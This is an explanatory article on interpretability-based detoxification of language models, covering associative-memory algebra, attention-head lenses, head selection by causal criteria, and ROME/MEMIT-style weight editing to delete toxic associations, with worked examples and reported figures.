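# Finding and erasing toxic associations in the weights of language models

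## How a transformer's weights can store an association

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. It learns to do this from very large collections of human writing, and it picks up whatever regularities help, such as a certain nationality or turn of phrase often coming just before an insult. A toxic association is a learned link that makes an insulting, hateful or otherwise harmful continuation more likely in a given context. Developers usually respond by training the model further so that it doesn't express these associations. Some researchers would rather find the associations in the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and remove them. Whether that can work depends on how a network stores an association.

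### Toxic output and how researchers measure it

Toxic output does not require a toxic user. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, took 100,000 sentences from English web pages, cut each in half, and gave the first half to several models as a prompt. They scored the results with Perspective API, a commercial classifier whose makers define a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to drive people out of a discussion. The classifier returns a toxicity score from 0 to 1, which one can read as the probability that the text is toxic, and the team drew the line at 0.5. (The classifier has faults of its own, among them a habit of overrating text that merely mentions a minority group.)

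GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, produced at least one toxic text in 25 attempts for 88% of the toxic prompts and 48% of the harmless ones. GPT-3, which is more than a thousand times larger, did so for 50% of the harmless prompts. Some of the harmless prompts that led every model to produce toxic text contained an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock expression such as "full of". When Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on non-toxic web text, its rate on harmless prompts fell from 48% to 23%. Further training on toxic web text instead raised the rate to 77%.

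Any method that lowers toxicity may also damage the model, so researchers report perplexity next to the toxicity score. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. A value of 20 means that the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

Safety fine-tuning is further training of a finished model so that it avoids or refuses harmful output. In the older recipe people compare pairs of answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning pushes the language model toward answers that the reward model rates highly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, trains directly on pairs of a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer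 y⁻ to the same prompt x, and minimises

−log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)] )

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from the start of training, σ is the logistic function, and β sets how closely training keeps the model to that copy. Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, most strongly for pairs the model still ranks in the wrong order. The formula does not restrict where in the network the change happens.

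### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the description that most work on their internals now follows. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is several hundred long in a small model and can be tens of thousands long in a large one. The vector then passes through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. The running total, called the residual stream, is the original token vector plus everything the layers have added so far. Whatever one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

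An attention layer consists of several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. A head's query and key matrices determine which positions it draws on, and its value and output matrices separately determine what it copies from them and in what form. Because the heads add their results to the stream, one can calculate what a single head contributed and, in principle, subtract it. An MLP layer, also called a feed-forward layer, works on one position at a time and typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. After the last block, the unembedding matrix converts the stream into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the model turns these scores into probabilities.

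Even a transformer with no layers can store an association. It can only embed the current token and then unembed it, so at best it approximates how often one token follows another. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Obama" following "Barack". The product of the embedding and unembedding matrices has an entry for this pair, but neither matrix has one on its own.

Because the stream is a sum, researchers can also interpret any vector that a layer adds to it by applying the unembedding matrix to that vector. Adding a vector u to the stream adds e_w · u to the score of token w, where e_w is that token's row of the unembedding matrix. This multiplies the token's probability by exp(e_w · u), before the model rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Sorting the vocabulary by e_w · u, a method called vocabulary projection, therefore lists the tokens that u would make most likely. The method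 ignores whatever later layers do with u, and it assumes that early layers represent tokens in the same way as the unembedding matrix.

### A linear associative memory

An associative memory is a store that one addresses by content and not by location. Krotov, Hoover and colleagues (2025), in *Modern Methods in Associative Memory*, illustrate it with a picture of a strawberry, which brings back the fruit's taste and smell. The simplest mathematical version goes back to Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*. Each memory is a pair: a key k, the pattern that triggers it, and a value v, what the store should return. To write a pair one forms the outer product v kᵀ, a matrix whose entry in row a and column b is the a-th number of v times the b-th number of k. The whole memory is the sum of these matrices:

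W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + vₙkₙᵀ

To read it, one multiplies W by a key. If the keys all have length one, the result for key j is

W kⱼ = vⱼ + Σ (kᵢ · kⱼ) vᵢ, summing over all the other pairs i

So the query returns the right value plus interference from every other value, in proportion to how much that value's key overlaps with the one in the query. Kohonen (1973) noted that recall from such a matrix is perfect only when the keys are mutually orthogonal, meaning that no two overlap. A space of d dimensions has only d mutually orthogonal directions, so storing more than d pairs leads to retrieval errors, as *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) points out for attention layers of this type. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) finds that, with random keys, the noise is proportional to the number of stored pairs divided by the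 dimension of the keys.

A memory with two key-value pairs can illustrate what happens when someone tries to remove one. Key k₁ stands for a neutral context and k₂ for a toxic one. Value v₁ leads to an ordinary continuation, and v₂ makes the word "lazy" likely. Both keys have length one, and their dot product is 0.6. Before anything is removed, the neutral context already retrieves some of the toxic value, since W k₁ = v₁ + 0.6 v₂, while the toxic context retrieves W k₂ = 0.6 v₁ + v₂.

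An editor who knows the stored pair exactly subtracts v₂k₂ᵀ. What remains is v₁k₁ᵀ, and the neutral key returns v₁ whole, without the contamination it had before. But nobody wrote v₂ into a trained network on purpose, and there is no record to consult. The editor may only be able to present k₂ and observe what comes back, which is 0.6 v₁ + v₂. If the editor subtracts that response as though it were the stored value, the memory becomes

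W − (0.6 v₁ + v₂) k₂ᵀ = v₁ (k₁ − 0.6 k₂)ᵀ

The toxic key now returns zero, so any test that queries only the toxic context will show complete success. But the neutral key returns (1 − 0.36) v₁, or 0.64 v₁, so the edit has also removed 36% of a harmless association. The fraction lost is the square of the overlap between the keys, which is 0.6 here. An overlap of 0.1 would lose only 1%. Erasure leaves the harmless association intact only if the editor knows the stored item exactly or if the keys do not overlap.

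An editor who also knows the neutral key k₁ can partly avoid this problem. *Variational Linear Attention* (2026) describes a memory that writes each new pair along the part of its key that is orthogonal to earlier keys, so that the new pair does not dilute the old ones. The editor can likewise subtract the response to k₂ only along the part of k₂ that is orthogonal to k₁. This leaves the response to k₁ unchanged, including its 0.6 v₂ of toxic content.

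| | Neutral key k₁ returns | Toxic key k₂ returns |
|---|---|---|
| Before any edit | v₁ + 0.6 v₂ | 0.6 v₁ + v₂ |
| Subtract the exact stored pair | v₁ | 0.6 v₁ |
| Subtract the observed response | 0.64 v₁ | 0 |
| Subtract the observed response, shielding k₁ | v₁ + 0.6 v₂ | 0 |

The overlap of 0.6 in this example is deliberately high. *TANSAR* (2026) used smaller overlaps, with artificial keys grouped into 64 topics so that two keys overlap by about 0.34 if they share a topic and about 0.04 if they don't. These correlations alone made the interference (measured as mean squared error) 4.2 to 4.5 times as large as with uncorrelated keys, but 50 deletions from a memory of 1,024 such pairs did not change the decoded value of any neighbour. Under the square rule, subtracting an observed response would remove about 12% of the value stored for a key on the same topic and less than 0.2% for a key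 on another topic. Careless deletion therefore mostly harms contexts close in subject to the one being edited, which for a toxic association would presumably be harmless sentences about the same people.

### MLP layers as stores of keys and values

The link between this algebra and real language models comes chiefly from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Leaving out constant terms, an MLP layer with m neurons computes

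MLP(x) = f(x · k₁) v₁ + f(x · k₂) v₂ + … + f(x · kₘ) vₘ

Here x is the residual stream at one position. Each neuron has a key, which is a row of the layer's first weight matrix, and a value vector, which comes from the second. The function f is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The neuron's activation is f(x · kᵢ), and the layer's output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. The nonlinearity is the main difference from Kohonen's matrix. It allows a neuron whose key matches poorly to contribute nothing instead of a small error, but it doesn't prevent all errors. According to *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026), transformer keys are dense and overlap, so recall mixes in values from other memories, although a sharper f reduces this.

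To find out what the keys respond to, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each key, they collected the 25 text openings that activated it most and asked graduate students to look for common patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. One key responded to passages about television shows, another to text ending in a range of times. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to surface features such as the last word, and keys in the upper layers responded to topics.

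The values fit this account less well. The team projected each value vector onto the vocabulary and checked whether its top token was the word that followed in the text that activated the key most. In the upper layers, the two matched for up to 3.5% of neurons, which is far above the chance rate of 0.0004% but still a small minority. In the lower ten layers they almost never matched, possibly because those layers do not encode tokens the way the unembedding matrix does. Memories also act in combination. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's overall top token was not the top token of any single value vector in it. Because the residual stream in this model has 1,024 dimensions, at most a quarter of the keys in a layer can be orthogonal to one another.

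A second paper, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022), tested whether the top 30 tokens of a value vector share a theme, which is a looser criterion than an exact match. One vector in GPT-2 promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". In a sample of 120 vectors from that model, annotators assigned 37% of the top tokens to a concept, compared with 16% for random vectors. The outputs of whole layers were harder to interpret than single value vectors once the annotators set aside function words and punctuation. These results are encouraging for efforts to find toxic content neuron by neuron, and some value vectors do point strongly in the direction that a toxicity classifier has learned. Researchers call these toxic vectors.

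Attention heads may also store associations, as MLP layers may. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study of training algorithms, counts the heads' value and output matrices among a transformer's associative memories. Researchers have also tried to decode attention heads in these terms.

### Changing weights and changing activations

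In the 2022 paper, Geva and colleagues also used the value vectors to reduce toxicity. In less than five minutes, they picked by hand ten vectors in GPT-2 that promote words such as "safe" and "thank". They then held the activations of the ten corresponding neurons at a high fixed value while the model generated text. On 1,225 especially provocative prompts from the collection of Gehman and colleagues, this lowered the share of toxic completions from 58.5% to 30.8%, whereas a list of banned words only lowered it to 46.9%. Perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3. The choice of vectors mattered a good deal, since ten vectors selected with a toxicity classifier instead of by hand only lowered the share to 52.7%.

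This experiment changed GPT-2's activations at run time but not its weights, so anyone who runs the model without the intervention gets the original GPT-2. Geva and colleagues write that their method does not modify the information in the model, only how strongly it shows in the output. An edit to the weights, by contrast, applies to every input and is included in every copy of the edited model.

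A change to the weights may suppress an association without erasing it. Suppression keeps the association from showing in the output, while erasure removes it so that nobody can readily bring it back. The two are equivalent in a single linear matrix, because writing −v₂ under the key k₂ gives the same matrix as deleting the pair. They can differ in a deep network, where a later layer can learn to cancel what an earlier layer still adds, or the context can stop activating a key whose value vector remains intact. *Memory Retrieval in Transformers* (Dinh, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compares this to having a word on the tip of the tongue, when retrieval fails although the memory persists. An observer who sees only the output cannot tell this kind of failure from a real loss.

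Before most of this evidence was available, Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models* to change specific facts in a model's weights while preserving the rest, and named removing unwanted biases as one use. They also warned that each fact is spread over many weights, each of which serves many facts. When they fine-tuned a model on the altered facts without any constraint, its accuracy on the unaltered facts fell almost to zero.

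One proposal for removing toxicity is to treat each harmful association as a memory. Researchers would locate the component that holds it, read its key and value in words, and subtract it from the weights without retraining. Supporters think toxic associations are discrete enough for this to work. Others think toxicity lies in a few directions shared by a great many weights, so researchers would need to remove a subspace rather than individual associations. Still others defend training, which uses examples of good and bad behaviour and doesn't require knowing where the harmful associations are stored.

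## Toxic memories in attention heads: decoding, building and subtracting them

Attention heads are a convenient place to try this proposal because an editor who can read one head's contribution in words can subtract the unwanted part and leave the other heads alone. Two tools from researchers at the University of Chicago and Argonne National Laboratory make this possible. One decodes a head's output into words, and the other turns words back into a vector that fits into the stream. Jordan Pettyjohn, a Colorado School of Mines student advised by members of that group, combined the two to remove toxic content from GPT-2 Small, the smallest version of GPT-2.

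### Decoding a head into words

Vocabulary projection may translate a head's output poorly if the head is well before the last block. In *Attention Lens*, Sakarvadia, Khan and colleagues (2023) therefore trained a separate translation, called a lens, for each head. A lens is a matrix with one set of weights for each token in the vocabulary. GPT-2 Small has about 50,000 tokens and a stream of 768 dimensions, so each lens has about 38 million parameters. Training adjusts only the lens, not the model, to bring the next-token probabilities computed from the head's output as close as possible to those of the whole model.

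In one of their examples, the prompt begins "The first Black president of the United States was a member of the", and GPT-2 Small completed it with "Ku Klux Klan". The top 50 tokens that the lens decoded from one head in layer 9 included "Confederacy" and "Confederate", which made that head a candidate source of racial bias. Sakarvadia and colleagues treat this as a lead, not proof, because they had not yet tested whether the decoded tokens reflect how the model reaches its predictions. They may not, since the lens learns to predict the model's final output and so may list words that other heads and layers are responsible for. *MicroLens* (2026) also points out that decoded words do not show whether the model uses the information.

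### Building a memory from words

Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Memory Injections*, studied prompts that mention their subject only indirectly. GPT-2 Small can complete "The Great Barrier Reef is located off the coast of", for example, but it does worse when the prompt refers to "the largest coral reef system in the world". The team suspected that the model has learned the name of the reef but fails to recall it in time to use it, so they supplied the name as a vector. To build a memory m from a phrase of q tokens, they add up the tokens' rows of the unembedding matrix:

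m = e₁ + e₂ + … + e_q

While the model processes the prompt, they add τm to the output of one attention layer, where τ sets the strength. If we ignore what later layers do, this raises the score of any token w by τ(e_w · m). Injecting "The Great Barrier Reef" this way raised the probability of "Australia" by 189%.

The team tried every attention layer and strengths from 1 to 15. On 106 hand-written prompts, the best setting raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 45% in GPT-2 Small and 68% in GPT-2 Large. On 1,000 prompts generated from templates, the gains were 424% and 204%. These larger gains are less impressive because the two models had initially given the right answer an average probability of only about 0.1% and 0.2%. In a more persuasive control experiment, common but irrelevant words usually lowered the probability of the right answer and on average never helped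 as much as the relevant memory, so the content of the vector matters. Sakarvadia and colleagues hoped that later work could use the method to remove harmful information and combat bias.

### Subtracting toxic memories from GPT-2 Small

In *Mind Your Manners*, a project presented at the SC24 supercomputing conference in 2024, Pettyjohn built memories out of toxic words and subtracted them, rather than adding memories as earlier work had. Pettyjohn first trained 144 new lenses, one for each of the 12 heads in each of the model's 12 layers. This took about 120 hours of GPU time per layer, or some 1,440 hours in total, a tenth of what the original lenses had needed.

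Pettyjohn finds toxic heads with a method called DART (Degenerate Attention Response Tracking). For each prompt and each head, DART takes the top 50 tokens from the lens and counts how many appear in a dictionary of toxic words compiled from two public lists. For Pettyjohn's example prompt, "I don't like you because you are", the lens lists "disliked", "basically", "kinda", "obnoxious" and "lazy", and the last two are in the dictionary. Pettyjohn averaged the counts over 500 toxic and 500 non-toxic prompts from a public collection of labelled comments. Judging by the scale of the published heatmaps, even the worst heads averaged only about a dozen matches out of 50 tokens. Pettyjohn accordingly describes attention heads as "not completely toxic" in a poster, which is a reason to subtract a memory from a head instead of switching the whole head off.

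Pettyjohn formed the memory by taking the tokens that DART had flagged in the most toxic head and converting them into a vector with the unembedding matrix, as in the work on memory injection. The edit multiplies this vector by an "injection strength" and subtracts the scaled vector from the head's output. A second procedure, TOXIN (TOXicity INtervention), measures the effect by scoring the model's text before and after the edit with Toxic BERT, an open-source toxicity classifier. Pettyjohn also measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles.

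The edit reduced measured toxicity by about 29.1% and increased perplexity by 5.2%. Increasing the edit's strength reduced toxicity further but also raised perplexity, to well over 100 in the worst cases plotted. Memories built from more tokens damaged the model's language more. The most toxic heads gave the largest reductions in toxicity.

This is a good result for the head-level approach. The editor sees a list of words before removing anything and can cross out any that don't belong. The edit is a single vector of 768 numbers and needs no further training, and the editor can adjust its strength or set it back to zero. The lens also appears to contribute something that a list of bad words can't, since the model collapsed when Pettyjohn built the memory directly from the toxic dictionary.

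However, the collapse may have more to do with the number of toxic words than with which ones were chosen. Suppose that one harmless word has an overlap (a dot product) of 0.3 with every toxic word in the memory and another has an overlap of 0.2. Subtracting a memory of n words at strength τ lowers their scores by 0.3nτ and 0.2nτ, so the difference between their scores changes by 0.1nτ. This change is τ for 10 toxic words and 40τ for 400. Even at τ = 0.2, the lowest strength Pettyjohn plotted, a change of 40τ would overwhelm the original difference between the model's scores for the two harmless words. A memory of randomly chosen toxic words, with as many tokens as DART flagged, would have been a fairer comparison.

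### What a subtraction does to neighbouring words

A stream with only two dimensions can illustrate the cost to harmless words. Let the unembedding rows be (1, 0) for "lazy", (0.8, 0.6) for "obnoxious" and (0.9, −0.44) for "tired". The memory is the sum of the two toxic rows, m = (1.8, 0.6). Subtracting it at strength 0.5 changes the score of each word w by −0.5(e_w · m):

| Word | e_w · m | Change in score | Factor applied to the probability, before rescaling |
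|---|---|---|---|
| lazy | 1.8 | −0.9 | 0.41 |
| obnoxious | 1.44 + 0.36 = 1.8 | −0.9 | 0.41 |
| tired | 1.62 − 0.264 = 1.356 | −0.68 | 0.51 |

"Tired" is not on the list, but it loses about three quarters as much as the listed words because its row points in a similar direction. The loss is the same wherever the editor subtracts the memory, including in a sentence about a nurse coming off a night shift.

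The example also shows that this kind of memory, unlike the key-value pairs of an associative memory, has a value but no key. Suppose the name of a nationality raises the score of "lazy" by 2 compared with a neutral prompt. After the subtraction, the score is 0.9 lower for both prompts, but the difference between them is still 2. Subtracting a constant vector therefore makes the model use the word less often, which a classifier would register as an improvement, but it leaves the association between the nationality and the word as strong as before.

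### A change of activations that can become a change of weights

Pettyjohn subtracts the memory while the model is running, so the edit changes activations, not weights. The edit can be written into the weights if the memory m and the strength τ are the same at every position of every prompt. An attention layer in GPT-2 adds a fixed bias vector b to the sum of its heads' outputs, and replacing b with b − τm has exactly the same effect as the subtraction. A fixed bias cannot reproduce an edit that uses a different memory for each prompt or acts only when a classifier detects toxicity.

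This equivalence weakens the claim that the edit targets a particular head. Since the layer adds its heads' outputs together, subtracting a constant vector from one head gives the same result as subtracting it from any other head in that layer. Finding the toxic head determines only which words go into the memory and which layer receives the edit. The edit suppresses toxic content rather than erasing it, because the head's matrices stay the same and the head continues to add toxic content, which the bias then partly offsets.

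An editor could change the head itself by altering its output matrix so that it can no longer write in the direction of m. This would affect only contexts in which the head writes in that direction, but it would still reduce the head's effect on the scores of harmless words. In the example above, the cosine of the angle between "tired" and m is 0.71. By the square rule for overlapping keys, which applies to directions in general, a head that wrote the vector for "tired" would lose 51% of its effect on that word's score.

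The evaluation also has gaps. Pettyjohn reports one pair of headline figures, without error margins, and does not compare the method with fine-tuning the same model. The dictionary and the classifier may also respond to many of the same words. If so, the toxicity score would fall even if the model expressed the same insult in words that are on neither public list. The lenses are also large, with about 5.5 billion parameters in total, some 44 times as many as the 124 million in GPT-2 Small. The edited model does not need them, but the person editing it does, and it is hard to argue that the method avoids the computation of retraining if the analysis requires training something 44 times as large.

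### Selecting heads by their effect on toxicity

DART selects heads by the words a lens decodes from them, but those may not be the heads that cause toxic output. *CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead selects heads by the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS), a criterion from the theory of causation. A feature of a head is necessary for toxicity if switching it off would make toxic text harmless, and sufficient if switching it on would make harmless text toxic. PNS is the probability that a text would be toxic with the feature on and harmless with it off.

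Nobody can observe the same text under both conditions, so the team estimated a lower bound from ordinary data. They fit a linear model that predicts whether a text is toxic from one head's output and 32 numbers that summarise what all the heads have in common on that text, such as its topic and style. Heads whose output contributed most to the prediction scored highest. Wang and colleagues do not claim that this fully identifies the causes of toxic output. For more direct evidence, they masked the highest-scoring heads in Llama 3 8B, which has 1,024 heads, and compared the result with masking the heads from which a simple classifier could best predict toxicity.

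| Heads masked | Toxicity score, PNS heads | Perplexity, PNS heads | Toxicity score, classifier's heads | Perplexity, classifier's heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 13.0 | 0.250 | 13.0 |
| 6 | 0.233 | 12.9 | 0.244 | 19.0 |
| 12 | 0.225 | 14.0 | 0.258 | 17.9 |
| 24 | 0.218 | 15.4 | 0.237 | 16.2 |
| 36 | 0.209 | 16.1 | 0.239 | 30.5 |

The PNS criterion clearly selects better heads. Masking them lowers toxicity steadily and harms the model's language less, although masking 36 heads still raises perplexity by 24%. Those 36 heads are 3.5% of the total, and masking them removes only 16% of the measured toxicity. The remaining 84% must come from other parts of the network, unless those parts compensate for the missing heads.

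The team's main method steers the heads instead of masking them. They took pairs of sentences with the same meaning, one toxic and one harmless, and calculated the average difference in each head's output. Adding a multiple of this difference to 36 heads at run time lowered Llama 3 8B's toxicity score by 27%, from 0.250 to 0.183, without changing perplexity. Steering the heads that the simple classifier preferred gave a score of 0.208 and a perplexity of 19.4. Across four models and three sets of prompts, steering the PNS heads gave the lower average toxicity in all twelve comparisons, though sometimes by less than the margin of error. Two of the paper's authors rated 60 outputs from each version without knowing which version produced them. They judged 18.4% of the steered outputs toxic, compared with 24.0% for the original model.

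Steering has side effects that perplexity does not measure. In Llama 3 8B, accuracy on a test of mathematical word problems fell from 51.4% to 46.7%, and the time to process an input doubled from 1.35 to 2.72 seconds. As with Pettyjohn's injection strength, stronger steering eventually ruins the text. With 72 heads and twice the usual strength, toxicity on one set of prompts fell to 0.01, but fluency fell to 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 2. The method also loses the appeal of head-level editing, because it never translates the content it steers away from into words.

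Wang and colleagues also offer a permanent version, which they describe as unlearning. It fine-tunes the weights of the selected heads to raise their PNS scores, with a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Toxicity fell from 0.250 to 0.220 when they trained 18 heads and to 0.231 when they trained 36. Adding steering to the 36-head version lowered it to 0.169. This method still requires training, so it does not show that toxic memories can be removed without it, and the paper does not compare it with DPO. The objective is also strange for unlearning, because raising a head's PNS score makes the head a better indicator of toxicity, which concentrates toxic content in the selected heads rather than deleting it. In the team's plot of one head, toxic and harmless texts are further apart after the training than before. Concentrating toxic content could make it easier to delete later,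 but the trained heads would have to account for much more than the 16% of toxicity that masking removed from the original model.

### Lenses for larger models

The lenses of Sakarvadia and colleagues would be impractical for a model like Llama 3 8B. Its stream has 4,096 dimensions and its vocabulary 128,256 tokens, so one lens would need about 525 million parameters, and lenses for all 1,024 heads would need about 538 billion. *Table manners at scale*, a Colorado School of Mines thesis (Pettyjohn, 2025), proposes a smaller design called Lora Lens. It keeps the model's unembedding matrix fixed and learns only a low-rank correction for each head, the product of two thin matrices. With a correction of rank 64, for example, a lens would need about 8.5 million parameters, roughly a sixtieth of the full size. The abstract states that Lora Lens remains as interpretable as the original and that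 edits to individual heads significantly reduce toxicity, but it gives no figures. The full text is under embargo until 11 November 2026.

In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) built even smaller lenses that work on any vector as wide as the residual stream, including the outputs of whole attention and MLP layers. A set of 194 such lenses for Llama 3 8B has only 102 million parameters, so size is no longer a serious objection. The team also repeated the toxicity experiment and found that the model's five most toxic heads carried about 35% of the toxic signal that the lenses detected. The same head ranked as the most toxic in every training run. On this measure, toxic content is highly concentrated, as the head-level proposal requires.

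The team then subtracted a toxicity direction at six types of location in the network. In both GPT-2 and the larger model, however, this worked best outside the attention heads. In the larger model, the intervention tended to work worse where the lenses detected more toxicity (rank correlation −0.43), though with only six types of location this could easily be due to chance. The inputs to MLP layers appeared highly toxic, yet modifying them made the model's output more toxic. The output's toxicity fell most when the team modified the outputs of MLP layers, where the lenses had detected the least toxicity.

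## Toxic memories in MLP layers: tracing, editing and deleting them

Pettyjohn and colleagues got their best results in MLP layers, which researchers were already editing to change the facts that language models recall. The usual approach, locate-then-edit, finds the layers where a model recalls a fact and changes the weights there so that it recalls something else. Two teams have adapted this approach to harmful output, but they disagree about which layers to edit.

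### How causal tracing locates a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, describe a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as the Space Needle, its location and Seattle. To find where a model retrieves the object, they run the model three times on a prompt like "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run they record every internal state. In the second they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens to obscure which landmark the prompt is about. In the third they add the same noise but restore one internal state, at one token and one layer, to its value from the first run. If the model outputs "Seattle" again, that state must carry information about the answer.

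The indirect effect of a state is the increase in the probability of the right answer when that state is restored. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring one state raised it to 0.4, the indirect effect would be 0.399. Researchers often restore five or ten adjacent layers at once, so the method identifies a region of the network more reliably than a single layer.

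Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at the last token of the subject, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. The team concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network respond to the subject by adding stored information about it to the residual stream, and that attention heads in later layers copy this information to the end of the prompt.

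### Writing a new value for an old key

To test this account, the team developed an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the second weight matrix of an MLP layer as a linear associative memory like Kohonen's. A key here is not a single neuron's key, as it was for Geva and colleagues, but the pattern of activations across all the neurons in the layer. The editor obtains the key k* by running the model on texts that end with the subject and averaging the activations at the subject's last token. The value v* comes from gradient descent, which searches for a layer output that makes the model predict the new object. A penalty keeps the model's description of the subject otherwise the same. ROME then replaces the matrix W with

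W′ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The difference v* − Wk* is the layer's desired output for this key minus its current output. The matrix C, which the team estimated from Wikipedia, summarises how keys are distributed in ordinary text. Multiplying k* by C⁻¹ turns it away from directions common among ordinary keys, so the edit disturbs other memories as little as possible. The denominator scales the change so that k* retrieves exactly v*.

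In the earlier memory with two keys that overlap by 0.6, C⁻¹k₂ is orthogonal to k₁ if C contains only those two keys. Setting the new value to zero then has the same effect as subtracting the observed response while shielding the neutral key, so any toxic content the neutral key retrieves also remains. A real layer has to store far more keys than it has dimensions, so C⁻¹ can only reduce the disturbance to other keys. By reducing it, ROME also protects the toxic content that neighbouring keys retrieve. This protection is desirable for facts, since moving the Space Needle to Paris shouldn't move other Seattle landmarks, but someone removing toxicity would usually want the edit to carry over to similar prompts.

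ROME works well on facts. Meng and colleagues inserted 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. The edited model almost always gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one, and did so for 96.4% of paraphrased prompts. For prompts about similar subjects, the true answer remained more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer was just as successful on the prompts used for the edits, but it lowered the share of correct preferences on similar subjects to 40.4%.

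The same group extended the method to many edits at once in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022). Their algorithm, MEMIT, puts all the new keys into a matrix K₁ and changes a layer's weights by

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

R contains the gap between the desired value and the current response for each key. C₀ plays the same role as C in ROME, but is multiplied by a constant that sets how much weight the old memories get relative to the new ones. K₁K₁ᵀ accounts for overlaps among the new keys. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that ROME and MEMIT optimize the same objective, except that ROME enforces the new value exactly, while MEMIT fits it approximately by least squares.

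For a single new key k, the compromise depends on a = kᵀC₀⁻¹k, which is large if k is unlike the keys in ordinary text. MEMIT moves the layer's response a/(1 + a) of the way to the target, which is 80% for an unusual key with a = 4 but only 20% for a common one with a = 0.25. The smaller change for common keys may matter for toxic associations, because an everyday phrase can trigger them.

MEMIT also spreads each change over several layers. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, it edits layers 3 to 8. The change to the first of these layers is meant to close a sixth of the gap, the next a fifth of what remains, and so on until the last closes the rest. After 10,000 simultaneous edits, GPT-J gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for 98.9% of the edited prompts and 88.6% of paraphrases. The score for similar subjects fell from 83.5% to 73.7%. Making the same edits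 one after another with ROME left all three scores near 50%. When *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) used MEMIT to edit GPT-J one fact at a time, though, the score for similar subjects also declined steadily as edits accumulated. Removing a model's toxic associations individually would presumably take a great many edits.

### From facts to toxic memories

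The first difficulty in applying this to toxicity is choosing the key, because a toxic sentence has no obvious subject, relation and object. Researchers who edit moral judgements have a similar problem. *CounterMoral* (2026) took the key for its ROME edits from the last token of the phrase that describes an action, and it edited a default layer without tracing.

In *On Localizing and Deleting Toxic Memories in Large Language Models*, Das, Kumar and colleagues (2025) used GPT-2 XL and about 1,298 prompts from the collection of Gehman and colleagues. Each prompt scored below 0.5 for toxicity, but its continuations averaged above 0.5. They divided every prompt into phrases, scored each phrase with Perspective API, and used the most toxic one as the key because it seemed the most intuitive choice. They had also tried the whole prompt, its subject, and its first and last phrases. The value was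 the first token of the toxic continuation. Using the entire continuation often made the edited model produce nonsense.

Das and colleagues traced toxic memories by adding noise to the most toxic phrase in a prompt and checking which restored states brought the toxic token back. For most prompts, the largest effects were in the first six MLP layers, while the effect for facts in the same model peaks at layer 15. They interpret this as evidence that early layers store toxic memories. However, the keys that Geva and colleagues examined in lower layers mostly responded to surface features such as the last word. The early layers may only identify the phrase that the noise has hidden, while later layers supply the toxic response.

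The team then compared two operations. Editing uses MEMIT to write a harmless continuation under the key, either the first word of a harmless reply from ChatGPT or a canned refusal. Deletion doesn't specify what the model should produce instead. It searches for a change δ to the model's internal state that minimises

(1/n) Σ log P(o | xⱼ, δ) + λ · KL(P before ‖ P after)

Here o is the toxic token, and the sum covers n versions of the prompt. MEMIT normally maximises the probability of a new token, but this objective minimises the probability of o. The second term measures how much the model's predictions change on a standard set of prompts, using KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions). λ sets how heavily such changes are penalised. A penalty is needed because log P has no minimum, so the search could otherwise keep making o less likely however much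 this damaged the rest of the model.

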